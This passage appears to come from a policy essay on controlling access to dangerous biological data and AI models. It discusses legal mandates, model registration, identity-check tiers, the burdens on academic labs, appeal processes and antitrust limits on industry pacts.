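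Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many US rules on risky biology bind only institutions that take government money, which leaves much of the private sector to voluntary promises. They want a law that covers all scientists. Lead researchers would classify their planned data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. An earlier article by Bloomfield and colleagues argued for compulsion on the grounds that society doesn't rely on voluntary agreements alone to protect people in medical research or to keep live Ebola virus secure.

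### Objections

To put pressure on companies that don't need a journal paper, McKernon and colleagues would require businesses that use an advanced model to check that its developer had registered it. An unregistered model would therefore lose customers, and the government could also fine its developer a percentage of turnover. Like the 2005 rule, this makes registration a condition of something developers want, in this case customers, which companies want more than publication. But it would need legislation, and it would do little about weights that people download for free and use in private.

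Academics would bear more of the burden than companies. Small organisations told NTI about the cost of hosting a model, drafting licences and checking each user's identity. This work continues for as long as anyone uses the model, but university staff leave and grants run out. NTI therefore wants funders to provide cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Assessing a model would cost much less than managing access to it, but few people are qualified to do it, and Smith and Sandbrink think this shortage could be the main bottleneck. A small laboratory might wait months for an assessor, whereas a large company could use its own.

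Some proposals would reduce the work by sorting users instead of studying each request. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of identity checks, modelled on the checks banks use against money laundering. It argues that filtering a model's output won't work, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. Identity checks are a reasonable response to that problem, but access would then depend heavily on who counts as a legitimate scientist.

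One worry is that controls will suppress good research. The US National Institutes of Health runs committees that decide who may use human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that some of their decisions have struck scientists as arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. To avoid these problems, they propose guaranteeing researchers a quick answer and an independent appeal, and lifting restrictions on data about any virus causing a major outbreak. One of NTI's interviewees said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

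Clear criteria would reduce these dangers. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is designing managed access for its own AI platform, and regards setting objective criteria in advance as a key challenge. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review risky manuscripts before submission. It also proposes that publishers, funders and security agencies develop criteria for cutting or delaying details when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit, but that test is as open to interpretation as the 2003 statement. The Montreal institute usefully suggested keeping a record of the papers that journals reject as too risky, with their field and the authors' institutions, so that researchers could look for bias.

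Competition law in the United States and the European Union might also be an obstacle. It can forbid rivals from jointly refusing to deal with someone, or from jointly restricting what they supply, without a good enough justification. The medical editors' pact was a kind of joint refusal, but its condition was easy to meet, applied to every author and gave readers more information. Journals that jointly required a dated assessment could probably defend that requirement on similar grounds. An agreement among AI companies to keep their weights closed would be harder to defend, because open models are cheaper and compete with the services those companies sell. The companies might profit from the agreement even if they were sincerely worried about biological weapons. A government that wanted them to withhold a model would do better to order it by law than to encourage a private pact.
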